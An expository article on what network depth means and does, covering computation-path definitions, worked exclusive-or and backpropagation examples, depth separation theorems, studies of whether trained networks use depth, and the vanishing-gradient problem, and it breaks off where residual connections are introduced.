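# Many-step computation in deep learning and what it means for understanding trained networks

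## What makes learning "deep"?

In machine learning, a programmer fits a function to examples instead of writing it by hand. The programmer collects inputs paired with the right outputs, such as photographs labelled with what they show, chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, and runs a procedure that changes the numbers until the function's outputs are close to the right ones. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning in which the function is a chain of many simpler functions, each working on the result of the one before, and the procedure adjusts the whole chain. The language models behind today's chatbots use deep learning, as do most systems that recognise speech and images.

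Older methods usually relied on people to convert raw data into informative quantities. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, tends to do well only after someone has done this. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes deep learning from conventional learning by the system's ability to form its own successive representations of raw data. A feature is a property of the input that a system represents in this way. Learned features can outperform hand-made ones when data are abundant, according to the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, though they may have no easily explained meaning.

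Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) dates models with several successive nonlinear layers to the 1960s at the latest, and adds that by the late 1980s researchers had found deep networks hard to train in practice. Deep networks began to win pattern-recognition contests in 2009. In 2012 one of them almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into a thousand classes. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI* that computer vision researchers then quickly gave up their hand-engineered methods. *The New Associationism* (2026) attributes these successes to many-layered networks trained in a particular way, rather than to neural networks in general.

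Size alone does not seem to explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues report that deep networks often generalise better (do better on examples they were not trained on) than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. This is a judgement from practice by three people who did much to build the field, and it does not explain what the extra layers contribute.

### Depth as the length of a path

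A trained network is an arithmetic expression. We can draw it as a graph, with a dot for every multiplication, addition and comparison, and a line from each dot to the dots that use its result. A computation path is a route through this graph from an input value to the output. The steps on a path must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before, while operations that don't need each other's results can happen at the same time. Depth is the number of steps on the longest path. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish deep learning from the rest of machine learning by the length of these paths.

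Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 8.1*, give a coarser version of the same idea. They write a network as

f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))),

where x is a list of input values and each function takes one list of numbers to another. Each function is a layer: a stage in which many simple units compute in parallel on the results of the stage before. The number of functions, n, is the depth.

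### Four kinds of model and their paths

Take first a linear model that predicts the price of a flat from its floor area x₁ and its distance from the centre x₂:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The path from input to output is about as short as possible, and the inputs never interact. An extra square metre adds w₁ to the predicted price whether the flat is on the main square or an hour away. An analyst can supply the product x₁x₂ as a third input, but then the model only learns a weight for an interaction the analyst has already found. Logistic regression passes the sum through a curve, which still lets the inputs affect each other only through their total. Linear models are themselves neural networks, as the textbook chapter *Linear Neural Networks for Regression* points out, with inputs connected directly to outputs.

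Decision trees are a harder case because their paths can be long. A decision tree applies one test to the input, then another that depends on the result, and so on until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. A path of twenty tests can combine twenty variables in an intricate way, but few inputs follow it. Suppose that every variable is 0 or 1, that all combinations are equally likely, and that each test reads one variable not yet read on that path. Then each test halves the number of inputs that remain on the path, and only about one input in a million reaches the end of a given path of twenty tests. For even half of all inputs to go through twenty tests, the tree would need at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, leaves. So a tree of manageable size has long paths for a few inputs and short paths for the rest.

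*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* notes that trees and multilayer networks can both represent any function of a set of discrete features. They differ in which functions they can represent compactly, and a learner with limited data will favour those functions.

Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods work by comparison. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples, finds the few that lie closest to a new input, and lets them vote. A kernel machine computes a similarity between the new input x and each stored example xᵢ, and adds up the similarities with learned weights:

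f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

A common choice for K is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The input variables do interact, since the distance depends on all of them, but in a way that someone fixed beforehand. The path also has the same few steps however many examples the machine stores: subtract, square, add, apply the curve, weight, and add again.

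The parity function shows a limit of comparing inputs with stored examples. Parity asks whether the number of ones among d inputs is odd. Changing any single input flips the answer, so an example's closest neighbours always have the opposite label. *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018), which summarises earlier work by Bengio and others, reports that a Gaussian kernel machine needs on the order of 2ᵈ examples and parameters to handle parity. With twenty inputs, that is about a million, roughly the number of possible inputs, so the machine is close to memorising every answer. According to the same summary, a network with a single layer between input and output needs only on the order of d² parameters, or about 400. Parity is therefore stronger evidence against fixed comparison with stored examples than against computation with few steps. Proofs that depth itself adds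 power need other functions or stricter conditions.

In a deep network, each unit in the first layer can take in every input. Units in the second layer take in the first layer's outputs, so the effect of one input on them can already depend on the values of the others. Further layers build on those interactions. Every case passes through this long sequence of steps, and training can adjust each step. Bengio and colleagues believe that deep networks do well because later layers can combine earlier features in many different ways, so the same early computation serves many purposes. In a decision tree, two branches that need the same intermediate result must each compute it separately.

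### A network worked by hand

Exclusive-or is parity with two inputs. It is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear model can compute it. For any y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). But exclusive-or requires the first pair to add up to 0 and the second to 2. Counting outputs above some threshold t as 1 and outputs below it as 0 doesn't help, because the same sum would have to be both more and less than 2t, so logistic regression can't compute exclusive-or either.

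A network with two layers is enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The network's four possible inputs give the following values.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
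| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This small example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The units h₁ and h₂ make up the first layer, and y makes up the second. The weights are the numbers that multiply values as they pass from one unit to the next. Here they are four 1s in the first layer, and 1 and −2 in the second. The −1 inside h₂ is a bias, a constant that the unit adds to its sum. Weights and biases together are the parameters. Training is the process of finding values for them, although in this example a person chose the values. The values in a row of the table, such as h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, are the network's activations for that input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

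The first layer is a hidden layer because neither the input nor the desired output specifies what its values should be. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes hidden units as features that are not directly observed but help with prediction. Here they are easy to interpret. On 0/1 inputs, h₁ is the number of ones, and h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The last layer takes the count and subtracts a correction when both inputs are 1.

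The network now has the interaction that the linear model lacked, since raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises y by 1 if x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is 1. This interaction depends on ReLU. Without it, the network would compute (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂ and is linear again. Even a thousand layers of weighted sums with nothing between them are equivalent to a single weighted sum. Deep networks therefore apply a nonlinear function, called the activation function, after the weighted sums of each hidden layer. ReLU is the standard choice, according to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

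### Why the number of layers is only a rough measure

Even the exclusive-or network has no agreed layer count. It has two layers if ReLU is counted as part of the layer whose sums it acts on, and three if ReLU is counted as a separate layer. Some writers also count the inputs as a layer. The choice of convention matters little unless someone compares counts that use different conventions.

Counting layers also raises more serious difficulties. Each layer performs many operations. A unit with a thousand inputs can multiply them all by their weights at once, but adding the products in pairs takes ten rounds. If the basic step is an addition of two numbers, a wide layer is therefore deeper than a narrow one. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so they contain both short and long paths. For these cases, Schmidhuber places a unit in layer k when the longest path to it from any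 input has k − 1 connections. This settles the numbering but does not show how much of the computation goes through the longest path.

A network can also use one layer many times. Recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, read a sequence piece by piece and apply the same weights at each step. To compute the parity of d inputs, such a network can keep a running answer and combine it with each new input by exclusive-or. *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* notes that this takes a fixed number of parameters. But the path from the first input to the answer gets longer with every input, which a count of distinct layers would not show.

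Schmidhuber proposed a measure that handles several of these cases, the depth of the "credit assignment path". The name refers to the problem of deciding which adjustable part of a system deserves the credit or blame for a result. He treats each input value and each activation as an event, and considers chains of events in which each may directly influence the next. A chain's depth is the number of events that come after the first connection, counting from the input end, whose weight training may change. In the exclusive-or network, the chain from x₁ through h₁ to y has depth 2. If the weights of the first layer were frozen and only the second layer was trained, the same chain would have depth 1. In some recurrent networks in the literature, training changes only the connections that lead to the output, so these networks have depth 1 however long they run.

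This measure describes how far back along the chain a correction may have to travel during learning. For most purposes it agrees with the length of the computation path in the running network, but the two differ when part of the network is frozen, because freezing weights changes what training can do without shortening the computation. The computation path is more useful for understanding a finished network, since that requires following all of the network's steps, including those that training never changed.

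Neither measure sets a threshold for "deep". Schmidhuber asked experts in the field for one, got no conclusive answer, and settled for calling problems of depth greater than 10 "very deep". Six years later, *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) still found no consensus. Schmidhuber also warns against equating depth with difficulty, since some networks can learn certain deep problems quickly, in some cases by guessing weights at random. Depth counts steps of computation rather than elapsed time, so a shallow network that receives a long stretch of input at once can relate events far apart in time.

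### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the transformer keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each. Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each position, the layer computes a "query" and compares it with the "keys" of other positions. It turns the matches into shares that add up to one, then mixes the other positions' "values" in those proportions and passes the result to the position. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a translation system that, while producing a word, attends to the corresponding words of the original sentence wherever they appear. The second part is a small feedforward network, built like the exclusive-or network but with thousands of units, which processes each position separately.

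A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A later layer can read what any earlier layer has added, unless something in between has cancelled it. The longest path through a transformer therefore passes through every layer, while the shortest follows only the additions and passes through none.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers in every pass, whether the prompt is a question about the capital of France or a request for a proof.

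Language models can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, the text a model produces for itself on the way to an answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the path to the final answer can run through hundreds or thousands of passes. Schmidhuber's definition already covered this case, since it lets the causal chain run out through the output and back in through the input when a system's actions may affect what it perceives next. However, information passed between passes has to go through a token that people can read, while information within a pass does not, and exact measures of serial depth account for this difference.

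### How depth has grown

Layer counts are still what developers publish, and they are good enough to show the trend. The table gives them for some well-known networks, beginning with AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet and ResNet-152 are image networks. The others are language models, and the last four have openly available weights.

| Network | Year | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
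| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 60 million |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 60 million |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | 48 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 61 | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 | about 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 61 | about 1 trillion |

Between 2012 and 2015, network depth rose nineteenfold with no increase in parameter count. Even then, very deep versions were not the usual choice. Bengio and colleagues note that the most common ResNet has 50 layers. Since then, nearly all the growth has been in parameters rather than layers. Kimi K2.5 has about 17,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet but fewer than eight times as many layers.

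Two corrections narrow the gap in that comparison. The Kimi models use only about 32 billion of their parameters on each token, which is still more than 500 times AlexNet's total. A transformer layer also contains more steps than a layer of AlexNet, with about four successive multiplications by learned weights, two in attention and two in the feedforward part. Counted that way, 61 layers come to about 244 steps against AlexNet's 8, a factor of about thirty. Depth has grown less than parameter count partly because extra units in a layer can run in parallel, whereas an extra layer can't start until the one before it finishes, which adds to the time every token takes.

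## What can many steps compute that few cannot?

A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, if the layer has enough units. Cybenko, Hornik and others proved versions of this universal approximation theorem around 1989, and it holds for all the usual activation functions. Any advantage of a deeper network must therefore be that it needs fewer units or fewer training examples.

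The theorem is easy to understand for a single input. Each ReLU unit contributes one bend, and a line with enough bends can follow any continuous curve. Eldan and Shamir (2015) note in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that the number of units need only grow in proportion to the range of the inputs and the steepness of the curve, and in inverse proportion to the error we allow. With many inputs, the required size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with ten cells along each of twenty inputs has 10²⁰ cells, and a function may behave differently in each. A deep network couldn't hold that many unrelated values either, so depth can help only with functions that have structure to exploit.

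### Folding a line

The clearest example of such structure comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts from a function shaped like a tent:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

This function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two hidden units are enough to compute it.

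Applying the function to its own output gives t(t(x)). As x moves from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) goes up and comes down again. As x moves from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls from 1 to 0, and t(t(x)) goes up and down a second time. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so k applications give 2ᵏ pieces. Ten applications give a zigzag with 512 peaks and 1,024 pieces. A network can compute this zigzag with ten hidden layers of two units each, 20 hidden units in total, because the weighted sum that completes one tent can feed directly into the ReLUs of the next.

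A network with one hidden layer has to build the same zigzag by adding the outputs of its units. Along a line, the output of a single ReLU unit is straight except at one point, where it bends. A sum of n units can therefore bend at no more than n points and have at most n + 1 straight pieces, so 1,024 pieces require at least 1,023 units. For twenty applications of the tent, the deep network needs 40 units and the network with one hidden layer needs more than a million.

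We can also divide the ten applications among fewer layers. A layer that computes several tents at once needs one unit for each straight piece it produces.

| Hidden layers | Tents per layer | Units per layer | Total hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Most of the reduction in units comes from adding the second hidden layer, and going from five layers to ten doesn't reduce the number again. More layers help only when the function is more jagged. With forty applications, the same construction takes about 2.1 million units in two layers, 1,280 in five and 80 in forty. Telgarsky proves the general rule that adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. The count of pieces therefore has the layer width in its base and the number of layers in its exponent.

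So far this rules out only an exact copy of the zigzag, and for most purposes a rough copy would do. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, deals with approximation by counting how often a function crosses a given level. At the 1,024 points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on, the zigzag alternates between 0 and 1. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has to reproduce these values, and we read any output of 1/2 or more as a 1. The network has at most 101 straight pieces, and each piece can cross 1/2 only once, so its answer changes at most 101 times as x increases. Between changes it gives the same answer at every point, which is wrong for about half of them. In total it gets at least 461 of the 1,024 points wrong, or 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

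### Depth separation theorems

A depth separation is a proof that a shallow network must be vastly larger than a deep one to compute a particular function. Complexity theorists proved such results for Boolean circuits, which consist of AND, OR and NOT gates joined by wires, long before anyone proved them for neural networks. In 1986 Johan Håstad proved that circuits of any fixed depth need exponentially many gates to compute parity, or even to approximate it well.

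The simplest case is a circuit that computes parity by feeding a row of AND gates into one OR gate. If an AND gate ignored one of the d inputs, flipping that input would change the parity but not the gate's output. Every AND gate must therefore read all d inputs, so it recognises only one combination of them. Half of all combinations have odd parity, so twenty inputs require 2¹⁹, or 524,288, AND gates. A deeper circuit can combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, using only 19 small exclusive-or circuits arranged in five levels. Håstad also showed that some functions have circuits of polynomial size at depth k but need exponential size at depth k − 1, as *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) recounts.

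These results do not carry over directly to neural networks, which can compute parity with one small hidden layer. Eldan and Shamir describe a version with about d units for d inputs. Each unit sums all the inputs and checks whether the total has reached a particular threshold (1, 2, 3 and so on), and the output layer alternately adds and subtracts the results. A Boolean gate can't sum its inputs, so whether a function needs depth depends on which operations count as one step.

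Telgarsky used the zigzag to prove a general theorem about neural networks. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units in total. No ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units can approximate this function with an average error below 1/64 over inputs between 0 and 1. The theorem also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and sums of decision trees.

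The numbers in this theorem are less useful than they look. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 units, but the theorem only rules out shallow networks with at most 1,024, so the deep network may well be larger. The limit on the shallow network first exceeds the deep network's size at k = 13, where the shallow network has 13 layers and the deep one has 4,402, while no well-known language model has even 200 layers. The tent calculation shows that real gaps can appear at much smaller depths, but it concerns the same very jagged kind of function, and *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) objects that the separation "relies on extreme oscillations". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers the separation's value conceptual, because it proves an advantage for some explicit functions and leaves open how common they are.

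Eldan and Shamir avoid the jaggedness and compare networks that differ by only one layer. They count the output layer and call these two-layer and three-layer networks, whereas *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) counts only the hidden layers, of which there are one and two. Their function depends almost entirely on how far the input lies from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can use the first to approximate the square of each of the d coordinates, add the squares to get the squared distance, and use the second to apply a one-variable function to that squared distance. The required width grows as d^(19/4).

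In a network with one hidden layer, each unit varies in only one direction, like a sheet of corrugated iron, and the network has to build a round pattern by adding such sheets together. Eldan and Shamir prove that the network's error stays above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d, however large its weights are. The function is fairly tame, since its steepness grows only as a power of d. But the theorem holds only when d is large enough and leaves its constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many inputs there must be before a second hidden layer is worth adding.

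### Do trained networks use this capacity?

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into linear regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. For a network with one input, these regions are the straight pieces of the zigzag. Composing layers can make the number of regions grow exponentially with depth, according to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). That growth is in the maximum number of regions. The minimum is one, which any network has if all its weights are 0.

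In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, reaching 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and counted the regions along lines through the training images. They found about one region per unit before training. The number fell early in training, recovered later, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value. At one region per unit, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units would have about 200 regions along a line, although Telgarsky's multiplication rule would allow up to about 2 million.

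Hanin and Rolnick also added a little random noise to the weights of a network that computes the zigzag, and most of its pieces disappeared. Weights that produce the maximum number of pieces are therefore fragile, and it would be surprising if training found them by accident. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that Hanin and Rolnick later extended the result to planes and higher-dimensional slices of the input, where deep and shallow networks again had similar numbers of regions.

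We should be careful not to conclude too much from this, because the trained networks were small and the task was easy. More importantly, counting regions measures only how jagged a function is, and Eldan and Shamir's round function needs a second hidden layer without being especially jagged. Still, the experiments suggest that if trained networks benefit from depth, the zigzag is a poor model of how they do so.

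Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, argue that training can't find the most extreme examples of functions that need depth. They study fractals such as the Cantor set, made by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining part, and so on. The network has to tell points in the set from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this with few units because each block of layers folds the copies of the pattern on top of one another, so later layers treat them all at once. For suitable distributions, a network of depth t with ten units per layer makes no errors, while a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2ᵗ⁻¹ units.

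Training usually uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose all the negative examples lie in the smallest gaps. A network with random initial weights has too few bends to separate these gaps from their surroundings, so it is a straight line on each tiny interval. The weight changes from the positive and negative examples then cancel. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, with high probability, the gradient is zero and the network stays at 50 per cent error. Random variation between batches may move the weights from their starting point, but the gradient is also zero almost everywhere nearby, so training is very unlikely to find a solution.

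Their experiments showed how much the position of the negative examples matters. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels. When the negative examples were spread evenly over large and small gaps, wide networks of depth 5 reached nearly zero error and did better than shallower ones. When most of the negative examples lay in the smallest gaps, accuracy fell sharply. In another fractal they tried, the Sierpinski triangle, the effect vanished once the networks were wide enough.

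Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient descent will fail to train deep networks on any task where shallow networks can barely beat guessing. They proved this only for the Cantor set and a particular way of choosing initial weights. If the conjecture is right, training will not produce the functions that show the most dramatic depth separations, and depth helps in practice on tasks where shallow networks already do reasonably well. They observe that shallow networks often do reasonably well on real tasks.

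In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2014) trained deep networks, then trained shallow ones to reproduce the deep networks' output scores instead of the original labels. On TIMIT, a standard collection of speech recordings, these shallow networks did about as well as the deep ones, in some cases with a similar number of parameters. Shallow networks trained on the labels did worse. So a good shallow solution of reasonable size existed, but training on the labels had failed to find it. For this task, at least, depth seems to have helped networks learn a good solution more than it helped them represent one.

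*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to image networks and got a different result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the imitating networks could have fewer layers than the original, but they needed several convolutional layers to reach comparable accuracy with a comparable number of parameters. This is evidence that depth does more than ease training, though failing to train a good shallow network doesn't prove that none exists.

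### Learning tasks that have levels

If depth mostly affects learning, the relevant measure is the number of examples needed. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) still describes a rigorous account of depth's computational advantage as a central open problem. The most promising work so far uses artificial tasks in which the answer depends on the input through several levels.

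*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a task, the Random Hierarchy Model. A program replaces a class label with one of m strings of s symbols, then replaces each symbol with one of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom row of sᴸ symbols and has to name the class. The m strings that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. The program draws the replacement rules at random before training, but no string may stand for two different symbols.

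With eight classes, three levels (L = 3), eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms for each symbol (m = 8) and strings of length two, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs of eight symbols each. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more than L layers need roughly the number of classes times mᴸ examples, which here is 4,096. In their experiments with two levels, networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. If that holds for three levels too, a shallow network would need millions. The comparison favours the shallow networks, because they only had to bring their error below seven tenths of the error from guessing, while the deep ones had to bring it below a tenth.

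Synonyms make the deep networks' task manageable. Two strings that stand for the same symbol occur equally often with each class, so a learner can discover by counting that they are equivalent, without yet knowing any higher-level rules. A layer that treats synonyms alike in effect replaces each string with one symbol, leaving a shorter input with one level fewer. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how many examples it takes before these statistics can be distinguished from chance, and the formula was the same as the one for the number of examples the networks needed. They also swapped synonyms in the inputs of trained networks. Swaps at the lowest level made little difference from the second layer onwards, swaps at the next level made little difference from the third, and so on.

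Deep networks lose this advantage when the task lacks these clues. In a version where every string occurs equally often with every class, the deep networks' accuracy stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. Parity is a special case of this version. This fits what Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found for fractals. In both cases, a deep network learns the whole structure only if it can detect part of it before working out the rest.

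It is harder to judge how far this applies to natural data. Cagnetta and colleagues put values they considered reasonable for CIFAR-10 into their formula: ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. The result is between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But this is only weak support, because the range is wide and nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs.

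*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes a different family of tasks. In its main example, the input consists of d random numbers. The target function forms √d weighted sums of these numbers, applies a fixed cubic polynomial to each sum, adds the results, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. Kernel methods need on the order of d² examples to do better than guessing. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d^1.5 examples to discover the weighted sums, after which it can fit part of the target, but it needs about d³ to improve further. A network with two hidden layers can learn the whole function with about d^1.5 examples, because its second layer learns the total, which leaves only a curve in one variable to fit. If d is 1,000 and we ignore constant factors, d^1.5 is about 32,000, d² is a million and d³ is a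 billion.

The full theorem covers only two hidden layers, trained one after the other on fresh data under several technical conditions. For deeper networks, Dandi and colleagues prove a weaker result that assumes the earlier layers have already learned their part. They also simulate ordinary training, in which all the layers change together, and report that the number of relevant dimensions also shrinks from layer to layer in that case.

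In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) study networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs, d, where each input is +1 or −1. In their simplest example, the target is a weighted sum of products: products of neighbouring pairs, then of groups of four, then of groups of eight, up to the product of all d inputs, which is parity in another notation. Parity alone gives gradient descent no intermediate signal to learn from, but this target includes products from every level. With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, and an eleven-layer network can learn the pairs first, multiply them to get the fours, and continue upwards. Ren and colleagues prove that the number of units, the number of examples and the running time all grow only as powers of d. They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activation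 functions and weights below a certain limit can't even approximate the target once d is large enough.

The second part requires the limit on weights. Each product depends only on how many of its inputs are −1, so a single hidden layer can compute it by adding up inputs, just as it can compute parity. Without the limit, one hidden layer of about 11,000 ReLU units could compute the entire target for 1,024 inputs. Ren and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that standard initial weights satisfy it when neighbouring layers have similar widths, but weights can grow during training. Their training procedure for the deep network is also unusual, because it fits one layer at a time and discards every product that the target does not contain.

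## How are the middle steps learned?

Ren and colleagues trained their deep network one layer at a time, but most networks learn all their layers together, from examples that specify only the final output. The label "cat" on a photograph doesn't specify what the third layer should compute. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986) that the training procedure must determine when each hidden unit should be active, and therefore what it represents.

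Usually many answers will do. The exclusive-or network worked out earlier counts the ones and then subtracts a correction. Here is another network for the same task:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Now h₁ is 1 only if the first input alone is 1, and h₂ only if the second alone is 1. Both networks are right on all four combinations of 0 and 1, so the training data don't distinguish between them. They differ on other inputs. If both inputs are ½, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

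### Backpropagation on a chain of three functions

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. We could measure these effects by nudging one weight at a time and running the network again, but with a billion weights that would take a billion forward passes for a single update. Backpropagation computes all these effects with one forward pass and one backward pass. Rumelhart and his co-authors note that David Parker and Yann LeCun independently discovered variants of it.

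Take a network with three layers of one unit each:

h₁ = ReLU(w₁x)

h₂ = ReLU(w₂h₁)

y = w₃h₂

Suppose the weights are w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 3, and the training example has input x = 1 and correct output 2. The forward pass gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 3. We measure the error as E = ½(y − 2)², which is 0.5.

The backward pass starts from the output. The derivative of E with respect to y is y − 2, which is 1 here, so a tiny increase in y raises the error by the same amount. The chain rule then gives the effect of each earlier value on the error by multiplying the rates of change along the chain. Since w₃ is 3, a tiny increase in h₂ raises y, and therefore the error, by three times as much.

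| Quantity | Calculation | Derivative of the error |
|---|---|---|
| y | y − 2 | 1 |
| w₃ | 1 × h₂ | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 × w₃ | 3 |
| w₂ | 3 × h₁ | 6 |
| h₁ | 3 × w₂ | 1.5 |
| w₁ | 1.5 × x | 1.5 |

Both ReLUs receive positive numbers here, so their slope is 1 and they don't affect the calculation. Each row needs only a derivative from further up the table and a value from the forward pass, so the software has to store the activations until the backward pass is over. In a wider network, a unit usually feeds several later units, and its effects through them add up.

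The last step subtracts a small multiple of each derivative, called the learning rate, from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are 1.985, 0.44 and 2.99, the output falls to about 2.61, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.19. With a learning rate of 0.1, however, w₂ would become −0.1. Then h₂ would be 0, the error would rise to 2, and all three derivatives would be 0, so further training on this example could not change the weights. Much of the difficulty of training deep networks is finding steps that are large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid this.

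The starting weights are small random numbers. If two units in a layer began with identical weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and remain identical. Gradient descent could get stuck at a poor solution, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely happened, except in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

### Why long chains were hard to train

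On its way back, the derivative is multiplied at each step by a weight and by the slope of an activation function. Early networks often used the sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0, where it is ½ × ½ = 0.25. Ten sigmoids in a row therefore scale a derivative by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The first layers hardly change, and the last layers have to work with the nearly random features that the first layers supply. Sepp Hochreiter identified this vanishing gradient problem in his diploma thesis of 1991.

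Larger weights do not reliably fix this. A weight of 4 would exactly offset a slope of 0.25, but large weights tend to push z away from 0, and at z = 5 the slope is below 0.007. If the product of weight and slope is greater than 1, the derivative grows with each step. A product of 2 makes it 1,024 times as large after ten steps, and the updates become unstable.

ReLU helps because its slope is 1 for every positive input. Better starting weights also help, as do normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) considered the problem largely solved by such measures for networks with tens of layers, but they then found a different problem.

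### Residual connections

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20 layers, even on the images it was trained on. That rules out overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A better solution must exist, because the deeper network could copy the 20 layers and let the other 36 pass their input along unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or an equally good one.

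Kaiming He and colleagues doubt that vanishing gradients caused the problem, since their plain networks used normalisation and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. They conjecture that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, though training for three times as long did not solve the problem.

Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x).

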